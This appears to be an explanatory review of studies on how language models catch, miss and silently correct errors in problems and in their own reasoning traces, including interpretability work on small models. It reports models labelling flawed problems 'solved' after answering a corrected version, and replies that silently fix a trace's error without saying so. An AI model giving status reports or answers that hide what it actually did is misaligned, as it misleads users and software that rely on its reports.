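GPT-6-Astra, Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems. Opus 4.8 rejected 7, Sonnet 5 rejected 3 and Haiku 4.5 rejected 2. Skill at solving problems only partly predicted how many impossible ones a model rejected. On a separate set of 25 sound problems, GPT-5.5 solved fewer than Opus 4.8 (16 compared with 19), but it rejected many more of the impossible problems (28 compared with 7).

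Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 each rejected 23 to 28 flawed problems and failed to reject 12 in total, though all 12 replies stated the flaw. In the beam problem, Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the rest of the problem, set it aside, calculated the answer with the end lifted, and reported "solved". Eleven of the 12 replies answered a corrected problem in this way. Anyone who read the whole reply would have learned of the flaw, but software that read only the status would have passed the answer on.

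This result calls for some caution because 8 of the 12 replies concerned the same type of beam problem and AI raters decided whether a reply had stated the flaw. However, Yang and Wang separately confirmed that the numbers fitted corrected problems. The result also affects how the tax results can be interpreted, since a model that can return only a number cannot state a flaw.

Weaker models failed in other ways. Sonnet 5 cited the impossible gauge reading as confirmation that the end of the beam had stayed down. In 14 of the 30 problems, it ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Haiku 4.5 based its answer on the gauge reading. Opus 4.8 stated the flaw in 8 of its misses, but in 5 of those it still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

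The wording of the status matters too. Yang and Wang retested four models from one provider, replacing "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking the models to name and explain the defect. Rejections rose significantly in three of the models, but three also solved fewer of the sound problems. A prompt that encourages a model to look for defects can therefore make it worse at solving sound problems.

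False alarms on the sound problems were rare except from the open model gpt-oss-120b, which rejected 14 sound problems and 10 impossible ones. It always said the calculation was too hard to do by hand. Without the sound versions, those 10 rejections would have looked like detections. The other 13 models named the actual flaw in 275 of their 279 rejections.

### Noticing a changed trace

In all of these tests, the inconsistency was in material given to the model. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four large open reasoning models (gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B) notice changes to their own reasoning traces. As with planted errors, the leading closed models could not be tested.

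The researchers edited half of the traces, so guessing whether a trace had been edited would score 50%. Some edits were drastic, such as deleting the second half of a trace or replacing the whole trace with another model's. Others inserted one sentence about the Amazon rainforest. When the prompt did not mention the possibility of changes, the models performed at chance and did not comment on missing halves or replaced traces. When the prompt did mention it, they usually scored a little above 50%, often by too little to rule out luck. They did about as well on other models' traces as on their own.

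Telling a model that its trace had been changed, and how, did not help it much to find the change. On questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, all four models located a deleted or paraphrased step only a few per cent of the time. They located the rainforest sentence, which is easy to find because it has nothing to do with the problem, in 42.5% (gpt-oss-120b) to 89.5% (Qwen3) of traces. When Napa and colleagues inserted a sentence that was on topic but did not follow from the previous step, the models' accuracy at telling edited traces from untouched ones fell below 50%. Always answering "no" would have scored 50%, so the models must have flagged some untouched traces or given unusable verdicts, as well as missing edits.

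This is weaker evidence about contradictions than it might seem, because none of the edits was designed to plant a false step like 3 + 4 = 6. A paraphrased step keeps its meaning, and a trace with half its text removed may still be consistent. A few of the replaced traces happened to contain contradictions, and Qwen3 caught at least two of them. In one, the reasoning correctly concluded that a physical theory had a certain property and then chose the option stating the opposite. Qwen3 cited this mismatch as its reason for suspecting a change. The experiment does show that these models rarely remark on odd features of their traces unless someone asks.

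### Contradictions that are not there

Models can also report a contradiction in statements that are consistent. In one puzzle with three speakers, A says that B is telling the truth, B says that C is lying, and C says that A is lying and B is telling the truth. The puzzle has exactly one solution, although it sounds like a paradox. If B is lying, then C must be telling the truth, but C says that B is truthful, which contradicts the assumption that B is lying. So B is telling the truth, which makes A truthful and C a liar, and this is consistent with all three statements.

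A's truth depends on B's, B's on C's, and C's on both A's and B's, so finding this solution requires assuming that one statement is true or false and checking whether that works. In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open models 56 circular systems of this kind, each with a single solution. The prompt defined its labels, including "INCONSISTENT", which meant that no assignment of true and false could satisfy all the conditions. This left the models less room for misunderstanding than in the logic puzzles.

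Each system had two matched versions with the same solution. In the non-circular version, Bae replaced enough of the cross-references with plain "true" or "false" that one could work through the statements in order. The formula version expressed the same conditions as constraints on variables, without any statements about truth. "INCONSISTENT" was the wrong answer to all of them, and Bae counted how often each model gave it:

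| Model | Circular | Non-circular | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% |

On average, the models reported a contradiction 31 percentage points more often in the circular systems than in the non-circular ones. The difference for Llama-3.2-11B could be chance, because that model called nearly half of all prompts containing statements inconsistent. All four models predicted the words of the circular prompts better than those of the non-circular ones, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain the higher rate for circular systems. Difficulty doesn't explain it either. The models got only 18% of the formula versions right, against 32% of the circular ones, but their usual mistake with formulas was to say that the answer was undetermined rather than to report a contradiction.

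Bae concludes that when models cannot settle a chain of statements step by step, they take this as a sign of contradiction. The main experiment cannot rule out that models were reacting to circularity itself, because none of its circular systems could be settled step by step. Results from a smaller set of 64 self-referential sentences give Bae's conclusion some support. Models called these sentences inconsistent 23 points more often when stepwise evaluation could not settle them than when it could.

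The test also included 36 circular systems that had no solution. The models called 64% of these inconsistent, but they also wrongly said this of 43% of all the circular systems with solutions. When Bae rewrote the 36 contradictory systems as formulas, the models recognised only 16% of them as inconsistent. Their answers seem to depend more on whether the statements look paradoxical than on whether they conflict.

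These models are small or older, and their individual verdicts were unstable. Bae first ran the prompts in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic inside a model. When he reran 256 of them one at a time, only 175 received the same label, although the average gap between circular and non-circular systems stayed at about 30 points.

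## When models go back on their own steps

Reasoning models often go back on a step without being asked to check it. The evidence in 2023 suggested this would do little good. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their accuracy sometimes fell when they tried.

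Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, argued that the difficult part of self-correction is finding the error. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. In one trace, the model dropped "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words alphabetically. People with no special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) for 52.9% of traces. When it reasoned about each step before judging it, its accuracy varied widely by puzzle, with 91% on tracking shuffled objects and 10% on logical deduction.

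To test correction separately, Tyen and colleagues cut each trace just before the known mistake. PaLM 2 then regenerated that step, with more randomness, until it differed from the original, and finished the trace from there. On the shuffled-objects task, 44% of the wrong answers became right and 7% of the right answers became wrong.

The phrase "can correct them" in the title overstates the result. PaLM 2 was not told that a step was wrong and only had to write a different one. Across the five tasks, between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers stayed wrong. Rewriting a randomly chosen step achieved 29% to 59% of the gain from rewriting the mistaken step, partly because the random step is sometimes the mistaken one, but probably also because a second attempt helps wherever it starts.

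Whether revision pays off also depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a share a of its answers is right, and revision fixes a share g of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − a)g − ab,

which is positive only if a is below g/(g + b). For the shuffled objects, g was 0.439 and b was 0.067, so revision would stop helping at an accuracy of about 87%. This limit is rough, since b rests on 3 of 45 traces, but it shows how a method that helps a weak model can harm a strong one. In a later summary of the work, Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, notes that earlier self-correction methods had broken more right answers than they fixed wrong ones.

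As late as 2025, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* reported that models had trouble locating the first error in a student's solution, even when given the correct solution. But a reasoning model can revise its steps while it is still working towards an answer, without being asked to locate an error, and this makes a very large difference on planted errors.

### The same error in the model's turn and in the user's

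The best evidence that models correct an error less often in their own turn than in the user's comes from Tsui, who tested identical errors in both. The blind spot, the share of accuracy lost when the error moves from the user's turn to the model's, averaged 64.5% across three sets of problems for 14 open models without reasoning training. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a smaller blind spot of 33% on GSM8K solutions, correcting 97.4% of errors in the user's turn and 65.5% of those in its own.

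Tsui also tried adding a single word after the error in the model's turn. The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models.

| Position of the error | One-step questions | GSM8K solutions with a planted error | Real errors from another model's solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's turn | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's turn, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's turn, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
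| User's turn | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Models vary widely around these averages. On one-step questions such as 1 + 1, Llama-4-Scout corrected 98% of the errors in its own turn, while Mistral-Small-24B corrected 4%.

Adding "Wait" reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%, to about 7%. This average includes the one-step questions, where "Wait" made the models score higher on their own errors than on the user's. Based on the average accuracies in the last column, the blind spot for real errors fell from 68% to 19%, a reduction of about 72%.

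Part of the effect comes from adding any word at all, which keeps the model from ending its reply at the error. The choice of word also matters, because "But" helped less even though it too keeps the reply going.

Every trace in the benchmark contains an error, so it can't show how often "Wait" leads a model to abandon a correct step. In the terms used above, it measures g but not b. "Wait" also doesn't guarantee a useful check, since R1-32B still confirmed the false egg total after it.

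### What reasoning training adds

Qwen3-14B can run with its reasoning mode on or off, which allows a comparison within the same model. Averaged over Tsui's three sets, it corrected 12% of the errors in its own turn with reasoning off, 84% with reasoning on, and 87% with reasoning off and "Wait" added. Most reasoning models had a blind spot close to zero, and a few did slightly better on errors in their own turn than on errors in the user's turn. One exception was R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on traces from its larger one. It answered 91% of the one-step questions correctly when the error was in the user's turn and 46% when it was in its own.

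Tsui attributes the blind spot to training data. In five ordinary collections of example replies, the median reply contains none of a short list of words that often open a correction, such as "wait", "but" and "hmm". In two collections of reasoning traces, the median counts of these words are 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are far longer, so these raw counts exaggerate the contrast.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces, almost none of them about mathematics. The model's blind spot shrank by 76%, and its accuracy at correcting GSM8K errors in its own turn rose from 2% to 36%. However, its accuracy on GSM8K errors in the user's turn fell from 65% to 56%, which accounts for some of the 76%. The blind spot is measured relative to accuracy on the user's errors, so it can shrink when that accuracy falls.

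Tsui then looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He placed each error in the model's turn and in the user's turn, and subtracted the hidden state at the error's last token in the user's turn from the one in the model's turn. The average difference gives a direction that separates the two positions. Subtracting this direction from the hidden states while Llama continued from an error in its own turn raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 2% to 26%, still well below the 65% it reached on the user's errors. Subtracting a random direction of the same size left accuracy at 2%. Adding "Wait" also helped a great deal, though it hardly moved the hidden states along this direction. Changing the apparent source of the error therefore seems to be only one of at least two ways to trigger a correction.

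All of these results concern errors that someone else wrote. Tsui cautions that the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss their own errors in ordinary use. Models caught 4% to 11% of natural errors when those errors were presented as the user's, which is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch.

### The spectral account

Training data can explain why models rarely write corrections, but *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a deeper reason. It suggests that a mistake in a model's own output disturbs the model's hidden state, and that this disturbance can grow as the model keeps writing, until the model assigns the wrong continuation at least as much probability as the right one. The model treats a mistake in the user's message as ordinary input and evaluates it from an undisturbed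 state.

To make this precise, they write hₜ for the hidden state at step t, and Jₜ for the matrix that describes how a small change in hₜ₋₁ alters hₜ. Over T steps, the combined effect is the product

F = J_T · … · J₂ · J₁,

which turns an initial disturbance δ into Fδ. The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, the factors by which F stretches or shrinks certain special directions. If ρ is below 1, applying F over and over makes every disturbance die out. If ρ is above 1, some disturbances grow.

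Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" sets off a correction exactly when its strength κ, the relative size of the change it makes to the hidden state, satisfies

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

The theory's assumptions do not fit the experiment it is supposed to explain. Tsui planted both errors as text, and the tested model's own computation produced neither of them. The error in the model's own turn is therefore ordinary input, just like the error in the user's turn.

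The theory also does not match how the models work. It treats each step's hidden state as the previous one plus an adjustment. In the language models that Tsui tested, this kind of addition happens from layer to layer within a single token. Attention heads carry information between tokens, so the wrong token remains available for comparison no matter how much text follows it.

The mathematics also has gaps. The spectral radius describes what happens when F acts many times, but a trace passes through F once. The matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it turns the disturbance (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is roughly ten times as large. Growth also doesn't imply that the model misses the error, since a large disturbance might be easier to detect than a small one. Even if the disturbance died out, the wrong words would still be in the text.

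Petrova and Vejsiu's condition for "Wait" fails for the models where it matters most. They estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which has a blind spot. That puts the threshold at (1 − 1.31)/(1 + 1.31), or about −0.13, so even a word with no effect would pass it. They concede that the threshold is vacuous when ρ is 1 or more and say that such models need further training first, but those are the models that "Wait" helps. Petrova and Vejsiu reproduce the effect of "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, where their own theory predicts no blind spot. Their proof also derives that κ must be below the threshold and then concludes that it must be above.

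The supporting data are limited and inconsistent. Values of ρ are reported for only four language models, and they are above 1 in the two with large blind spots and below 1 in the two with small ones. Tsui's explanation would fit all four equally well, because the two with small blind spots are reasoning models. Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% across the four models before any intervention, but their individual figures (64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%) average 36%. For now, the training data are the better explanation.

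### Position and authorship

Tsui found that models treat their own text very differently from other text. This seems to conflict with the finding of Napa and colleagues that models detect edits to their own traces about as well as edits to other models' traces.

The two experiments test different senses of a model's "own" text. Tsui tested position by moving the same text, which the tested model had not written, between two places in the conversation (GPT-4.1 wrote the GSM8K errors). Napa and colleagues tested authorship by presenting all the traces as the model's own reasoning and varying which model had really written them. Both results would follow if models respond to where a text stands in the conversation and have little ability to recognise their own writing.

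The studies also measured different responses. Tsui counted corrected answers, while Napa and colleagues asked models whether someone had edited the trace. A model could fix a wrong sum without suspecting any editing. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) alters the model's answer and checks whether the model reacts without being prompted. It cites earlier evidence that models tend to say "yes" when asked whether they detected something, which makes such answers hard to interpret.

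### Late revision in 6,000 traces

Reasoning models revise their steps readily, which raises the question of how often those revisions fix anything. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined 6,000 traces from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. The researchers did not plant any of the errors.

The same model, with its reasoning mode off, scored each line from 0 to 100 for how strongly it went back on earlier work. It gave low scores to lines that only proposed a check, and higher scores to lines that noted a problem or abandoned an approach. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi counted two or more backtracks as a burst if each began within 500 words of the one before. The table shows their results when the minimum score for a backtrack ranged from 20 to 40.

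| | Right answers, 2024 | Wrong answers, 2024 | Right answers, 2025 | Wrong answers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces with a backtrack | 93–96% | nearly 100% | 94–96% | nearly 100% |
| Median position of the first | 2,000 words | 3,000 words | 1,700 words | 2,500 words |
| Bursts per trace | 1.8–1.9 | 4.7–4.8 | 2.1–2.3 | 4.4–4.5 |
| Share of lines that backtrack in the last twentieth of the trace | 4–5% | 21–25% | 3% | 13–15% |

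Nearly every successful trace reverses an earlier step, usually sooner than unsuccessful traces do, so backtracking alone is not a sign of failure. Unlike successful traces, those that end in a wrong answer keep revising, in clusters, until the end.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found more bursts in wrong traces than in right ones for eleven other combinations of model and test. The difference was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Qwen3-8B averaged 0.77 bursts in right traces and 1.05 in wrong ones.

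Late revision does not necessarily cause wrong answers. The bursts may instead occur because the model has not yet found a solution. The averages also combine easy and hard problems, and hard problems probably lead to both more revision and more wrong answers. That would create a difference between right and wrong traces even if revision were harmless. Comparing right and wrong traces of the same problem would be more informative.

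Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tried using bursts as an early warning, but this worked less well than they suggest. After 2,000 words, their filter discarded 22% of the 2024 traces and 27% of the 2025 traces. The remaining traces were right 73.5% and 64.5% of the time, compared with 73.2% and 64.5% without a filter, so discarding traces at random would have done about as well. After 5,000 words, the filter lowered accuracy to 68.2% and 60.2%. The filter looks good in their comparison only because the alternative is to discard every trace longer than the limit, which at 2,000 words leaves an accuracy of 10% and 7%.

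By 12,000 words the filter did help, raising accuracy to 79.4% and 69.3%. But discarding every trace longer than 12,000 words raised it slightly more, to 80.6% and 71.7%, without any analysis of backtracking. Wrong traces were much longer than right ones. In 2024, their median length was 14,898 words, compared with 5,752 for right ones.

### Steps with no effect on the answer

A revision can also be correct and still have no effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each step of a trace affects the answer in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* "Aha moment" is the popular name for the point where a model pauses to check itself.

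They cut the trace right after a step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability that the model gives the answer it reached with the full trace. Then they slightly change the numbers in that step and measure the probability again. The difference shows whether the answer needs the step. They repeat both measurements after also changing the numbers in all the earlier steps, which shows whether the step can lead to the answer when the rest of the trace is unreliable. The score is the average of the two differences, ignoring their signs:

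score = ½(|difference with earlier steps intact| + |difference with earlier steps changed|).

In the egg problem, the model correctly finds that 9 eggs are left, then adds a check: "3 + 4 = 7, and 16 − 7 = 9." The probabilities here are invented. With the earlier steps intact, the probability of answering 18 is 0.95 with this check and 0.94 when the check's numbers are altered, a difference of 0.01. With the earlier steps changed, the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.20, a difference of 0.40. The score is the average of the two differences, 0.205. The check made little difference this time, but it could have led the model to the right answer after an earlier mistake.

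Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% of those by Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. The scores are meaningful, since removing the lower-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

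A low score means that the answer did not depend on the particular numbers in a step. "Decorative" is still too strong a word for many of these steps, because the model may have silently corrected the changed number or solved the problem from scratch, as with planted errors.

However, a correct check sometimes fails to change a wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues found cases where the earlier steps contained errors, a later check was right, and the model still answered wrongly. They took the average difference in hidden states between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the hidden states of the correct check. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of the cases. Because that layer was chosen from many for its result, a new test would probably give a somewhat lower figure.

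### Reversals in latent reasoning

Some experimental models, called latent reasoning models, revise their answers without writing anything. They do their intermediate work by passing hidden states through the same layers many times. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied one such model, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn-0125, on 260 four-option multiple-choice questions. Huginn's developers had trained it to answer after any number of passes, so Cui and Ye could read its current answer at each of 30 passes.

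One question states that starfish are not fish and asks how to classify them. The model first favored "fish", the option closest in meaning to the question, then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". Cui and Ye counted a reversal when one option led for at least three passes in a row and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. Reversals occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest.

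That 34% must be a relative figure. The new answer was right in 52% of reversals, so a relative difference of 34% would put the other cases at about 39%. A difference of 34 percentage points would put them at 18%, which is worse than guessing among four options.

Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because the cases with and without a reversal involve different questions. Comparing the answers before and after each reversal would be better, and their data nearly allow it. They report that the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question in 72% of reversals, the second closest in 22% and the least close in 6%. These add up to 100%, so every abandoned answer in the breakdown was wrong. If the breakdown covers every reversal, the model never gave up a right answer, and every 100 reversals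 produced a net gain of 52 right answers. If it leaves out cases where the model dropped a right answer, the figures don't show how much harm the reversals did.

The model searched more when the choice was harder. Its answer probabilities took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question. When no option was right, the probabilities stayed spread out to the end. No one knows whether larger models or ordinary reasoning models do anything similar between the words they write.

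### Telling repair from repetition

The most direct way to judge a revision is to compare the model's answers immediately before and after it. Zhao and colleagues get these answers by cutting the trace at each point and adding "The final result is". In the egg problem, where the correct answer is 18, a revision that changes the answer from 20 to 18 fixes an error, and one that changes it from 18 to 20 introduces one. If the answer stays at 20, the revision achieved nothing. If it stays at 18, the revision may still have been a sound check that found no error.

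Published measures of revision often ignore right answers that become wrong. *Aha Moment Revisited* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, proposes two measures. The first is the accuracy of the chosen answers that contain an aha moment, which mixes the effect of the revision with the difficulty of the problem. The second is how often an aha moment led to a right answer on problems where the chosen answer was wrong. This comes closer to measuring repair, but a model that changed its answers at random would sometimes score well, because changing right answers to wrong ones doesn't lower the score.

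The before-and-after comparison also needs a control. PaLM 2 gained a good deal from rewriting steps chosen at random, so any second attempt might have produced the right answer that follows a revision. A tester can cut the trace just before the "Wait", let the model continue many times, and compare the continuations that contain a revision with those that don't. This keeps the problem and the earlier text the same, but the model's own output still determines which continuations contain a revision. A fairer test would add "Wait" to a random half of the continuations, and do the same with traces that contain no error.

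A check can catch a mistake only if it redoes the faulty step or reaches the result another way. R1-32B redid the faulty sum in the lemonade problem but not in the allowance problem. Changing the numbers in the revision and seeing whether the answer changes gives further evidence of whether the model used it, though the model may correct the changed numbers without saying so.

Someone who has only a finished trace can't run these experiments, but can check whether the revision contains a calculation that the earlier text lacks, and whether the final answer agrees with that calculation. Counting how often the model writes "Wait" is much less useful, because over 90% of Qwen3-8B's successful AIME traces also went back on an earlier step.

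## How errors are checked and silently corrected inside the model

A reasoning trace can show that a model revised a step, but not how it found the mistake. The trace also can't explain how a model still gives the right answer when a mistake in the trace goes uncorrected. Researchers have looked for explanations in the hidden states and attention heads of small open models, starting with one-line sums.

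### Judging a one-line sum

Bertolazzi and colleagues gave four models short word problems with solutions and asked whether each solution contained a mistake. Each prompt ended with "The above reasoning is", and the model's next word, such as "valid" or "invalid", counted as its verdict. The models therefore could not work anything out in writing before answering.

Every sum added two single-digit numbers and came to between 10 and 19. The researchers replaced the correct total with another number from that range in the sum ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"), in the conclusion ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples") or in both ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). They paired each faulty solution with a correct one and gave credit only when the model judged both solutions correctly.

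| Model | Wrong number in the sum | Wrong number in the conclusion | Same wrong number in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Guessing at random on each solution would get 25% of the pairs right, and always answering "valid" would get none. When the two wrong numbers matched, three of the four models did worse than random guessing. All four still gave the correct result every time they had to complete the sum themselves.

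The mathematics-trained Qwen model had the best score when the numbers differed and the worst when they matched. A model that redid the addition would do about equally well in the first and last columns, since the sum is wrong in both. These scores look much more like those of a model that compares the two written numbers.

### Heads that compare digits

Bertolazzi and colleagues estimated how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the verdict, then looked for the smallest set that preserved the model's preference for "invalid" over "valid". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 245 connections were enough for errors in the sum and 53 for errors in the conclusion. The two sets shared 49 connections, and those 49 alone preserved about 80% of the preference.

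The model therefore seems to use much the same mechanism wherever the error is. That makes sense for a comparison of two numbers, because a mismatch between 16 and 13 shows that one of them is wrong but not which one. Most of the 53 connections are in the middle layers, at the number in the conclusion, which is the first point where the model has both numbers to compare.

Components called consistency heads respond to matching digits. The numbers being compared all begin with 1, so only the second digit can reveal a mismatch. Some other heads do the opposite, with high weights when the numbers differ.

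Patching the attention weights of the consistency heads made all four models much better at detecting matching errors. The patch covered six heads each in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama, five in Phi-3, and only two in the Qwen model trained on mathematics.

The researchers also multiplied the transferred weights by between 3.1 and 3.4. A head's attention weights normally add up to 1, so this put the patched heads well outside their usual range. As a control, the researchers patched the same number of randomly chosen heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, all six consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, and none of the random ones are. The experiment shows that the consistency heads can change the verdict, but a control with other heads from the same two layers would have been more convincing.

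### Why the correct sum comes too late

Bertolazzi and colleagues propose that the check doesn't use the correct sum, such as 13 for 5 + 8, because the check happens before that sum is available. As part of their evidence, they found that probes could read the correct sum only from the later of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers, well after the consistency heads. Both written numbers in these texts were wrong, so the probes could not get the correct sum from them. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that probes recovered the correct result from Phi-3's final layers with over 90% accuracy.

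The order matters because a head in layer 12 can read earlier tokens only as they are represented at the input to that layer. If layer 22 computes the 13 while the model processes the sum, a head in layer 12 cannot access it when the model processes the conclusion, even though the conclusion comes later in the text.

The researchers tested this explanation by making the result available to the lower layers. They took the layer-22 hidden state at the first digit of "16" and added it to the layer-1 hidden state at the second digit. The model predicts the second digit from the first digit's position, so the layer-22 state there probably contains the correct digit, 3. After the addition, the middle layers would have information about both the 3 and the 6 at the same position.

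Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on matching errors rose from 12% to roughly 93%. It still caught errors that were only in the sum about as well as before, so the added state had not simply overwritten what was there. The mathematics-trained Qwen model and Phi-3 also improved a lot, but Llama gained much less, which the researchers attribute to how crude the method is.

Bertolazzi and colleagues do not say whether they also added the state when the model judged the correct solutions. If they did, a general push towards "invalid" can't explain the gain, because the model would have rejected those solutions and got the pairs wrong. If they didn't, such a push could explain part of the gain.

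Phi-3 gives the explanation some further support. It was the best of the four models at catching matching errors, and its middle layers already contain much information about the correct sum. However, the mathematics-trained Qwen model was the worst, even though its middle layers also contain some of this information. With only four models, neither case is strong evidence.

The results cover models of up to 3.8 billion parameters that give one-word verdicts on single-digit addition. Larger models may compute the sum in earlier layers, and longer calculations may involve different components. The method for finding the important connections is approximate and can miss some.

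The proposed delay would matter much less for a model that can write out a calculation before it judges the answer. Once the model has written "5 + 8 = 13", its lowest layers can read the result from the next token on, and consistency heads could then compare that 13 with the earlier 16. This may be one reason reasoning models are so much better at correcting planted errors, although Bertolazzi and colleagues did not test any reasoning models.

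### When matching is the right check

Some tasks can be checked just by comparing written numbers. In the number game CountDown, a player might have to combine 20, 14 and 40 to make 28. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on this game until its traces became completely regular, listing one attempt after another and marking each as "not 28" or "this works".

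When the model reached a correct solution, 33 of its 576 attention heads put at least a tenth of their attention on the target number in the question. When Lee and colleagues switched off just three of these heads, all in layer 17, the model marked its correct solutions as failures and kept searching in nearly all of 300 test cases.

The general reasoning model R1-14B was harder to disrupt. When Lee and colleagues switched off 351 of its 1,920 heads during the same game, the model usually began by rejecting a correct solution, but then wrote a line such as "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." Other parts of the model could evidently still make the comparison.

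Lee and colleagues distinguish between checking a step against something in the text and against general knowledge. CountDown requires only the first kind of check, because the question gives the target. Detecting the false line 3 + 4 = 6 in the egg problem requires the second kind, unless the model first writes out the correct sum. Lee and colleagues suspect that models use similar internal directions for both, but they have no evidence for this yet.

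A longer trace can contain both conflicting claims. *Thought Anchors* (2025) describes a trace in which a reasoning model first answered a problem with 20 bits, later noticed a discrepancy, and then resolved it. Blocking attention to individual sentences revealed links from the first answer to the sentence about the discrepancy, and from both of these to the sentences that resolved it. This is a single example and the paper calls the pattern tentative, but it suggests that attention can connect two conflicting conclusions dozens of sentences apart.

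### Silent correction

When Phan and colleagues planted false sums at the start of reasoning traces, the models often gave the right answer without writing any such comparison. The researchers tested Qwen3-4B and three R1 models on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

Phan and colleagues used a small language model to grade the conclusion of each trace and the final answer separately. They counted a correction as silent if the conclusion was wrong but the answer was right, and as explicit if both were right. The explicit label doesn't always mean that the trace stated the correction, because a trace can return to the right number without mentioning a mistake.

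On GSM8K, the R1 models silently corrected 55% to 78% of the planted errors and corrected fewer than 6% in the trace. On MATH500, they silently corrected 41% to 59%. Qwen3-4B corrected more errors in the trace, 43% on GSM8K and 82% on MATH500. It silently corrected another 20% on GSM8K. Its silent correction rate on MATH500 is 10.8% in the paper's main text but 5.8% in an appendix. Qwen3-4B may correct more in the trace on MATH500 because harder problems lead to longer traces with more checks, but Phan and colleagues did not test this.

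These corrections are not entirely silent, because the correct sum often appears in the reply. In the egg problem, R1-32B wrote a complete new solution in its reply, including the line "3+4 = 7 eggs/day", without mentioning that the trace had a different result. Someone who saw only the reply would find nothing wrong with it. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes that a final answer should follow from the conclusion of the trace, a standard this reply does not meet even though its answer is correct.

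Yee and colleagues reported silent corrections in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 70B two years before Phan and colleagues, who believed they were the first to document this behaviour. However, Yee and colleagues did not separate the trace from the reply.

Yee and colleagues also argued that spoken and silent corrections come from distinct mechanisms, because the same change affects them differently. In GPT-4, making the right number harder to recover from the text greatly reduced spoken corrections but had a smaller effect on silent ones. Adding typos led GPT-4 to make more spoken corrections and fewer silent ones, whereas Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3 made more silent ones.

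Yee and colleagues conclude that whatever increases one kind of correction, silent or explicit, decreases the other, but in their results Llama-3 made more of both when the errors were larger. A single mechanism could also produce most of these patterns if the model mentions a mistake only when the evidence for it is strong enough. They studied only the models' text, so they could not tell whether the two kinds of correction come from one mechanism or separate ones.

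### Planted and natural errors

Phan and colleagues found silent corrections in at most 1.9% of runs without planted errors. In the great majority of those runs, the trace was right and there was nothing to correct. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, includes only the runs with a wrong trace.

| Model (GSM8K) | Silent corrections after a planted error | Silent corrections without one | Share of naturally wrong traces followed by a right answer |
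|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 0.2% | about 5% |
| R1-8B | 55.1% | 1.9% | about 11% |
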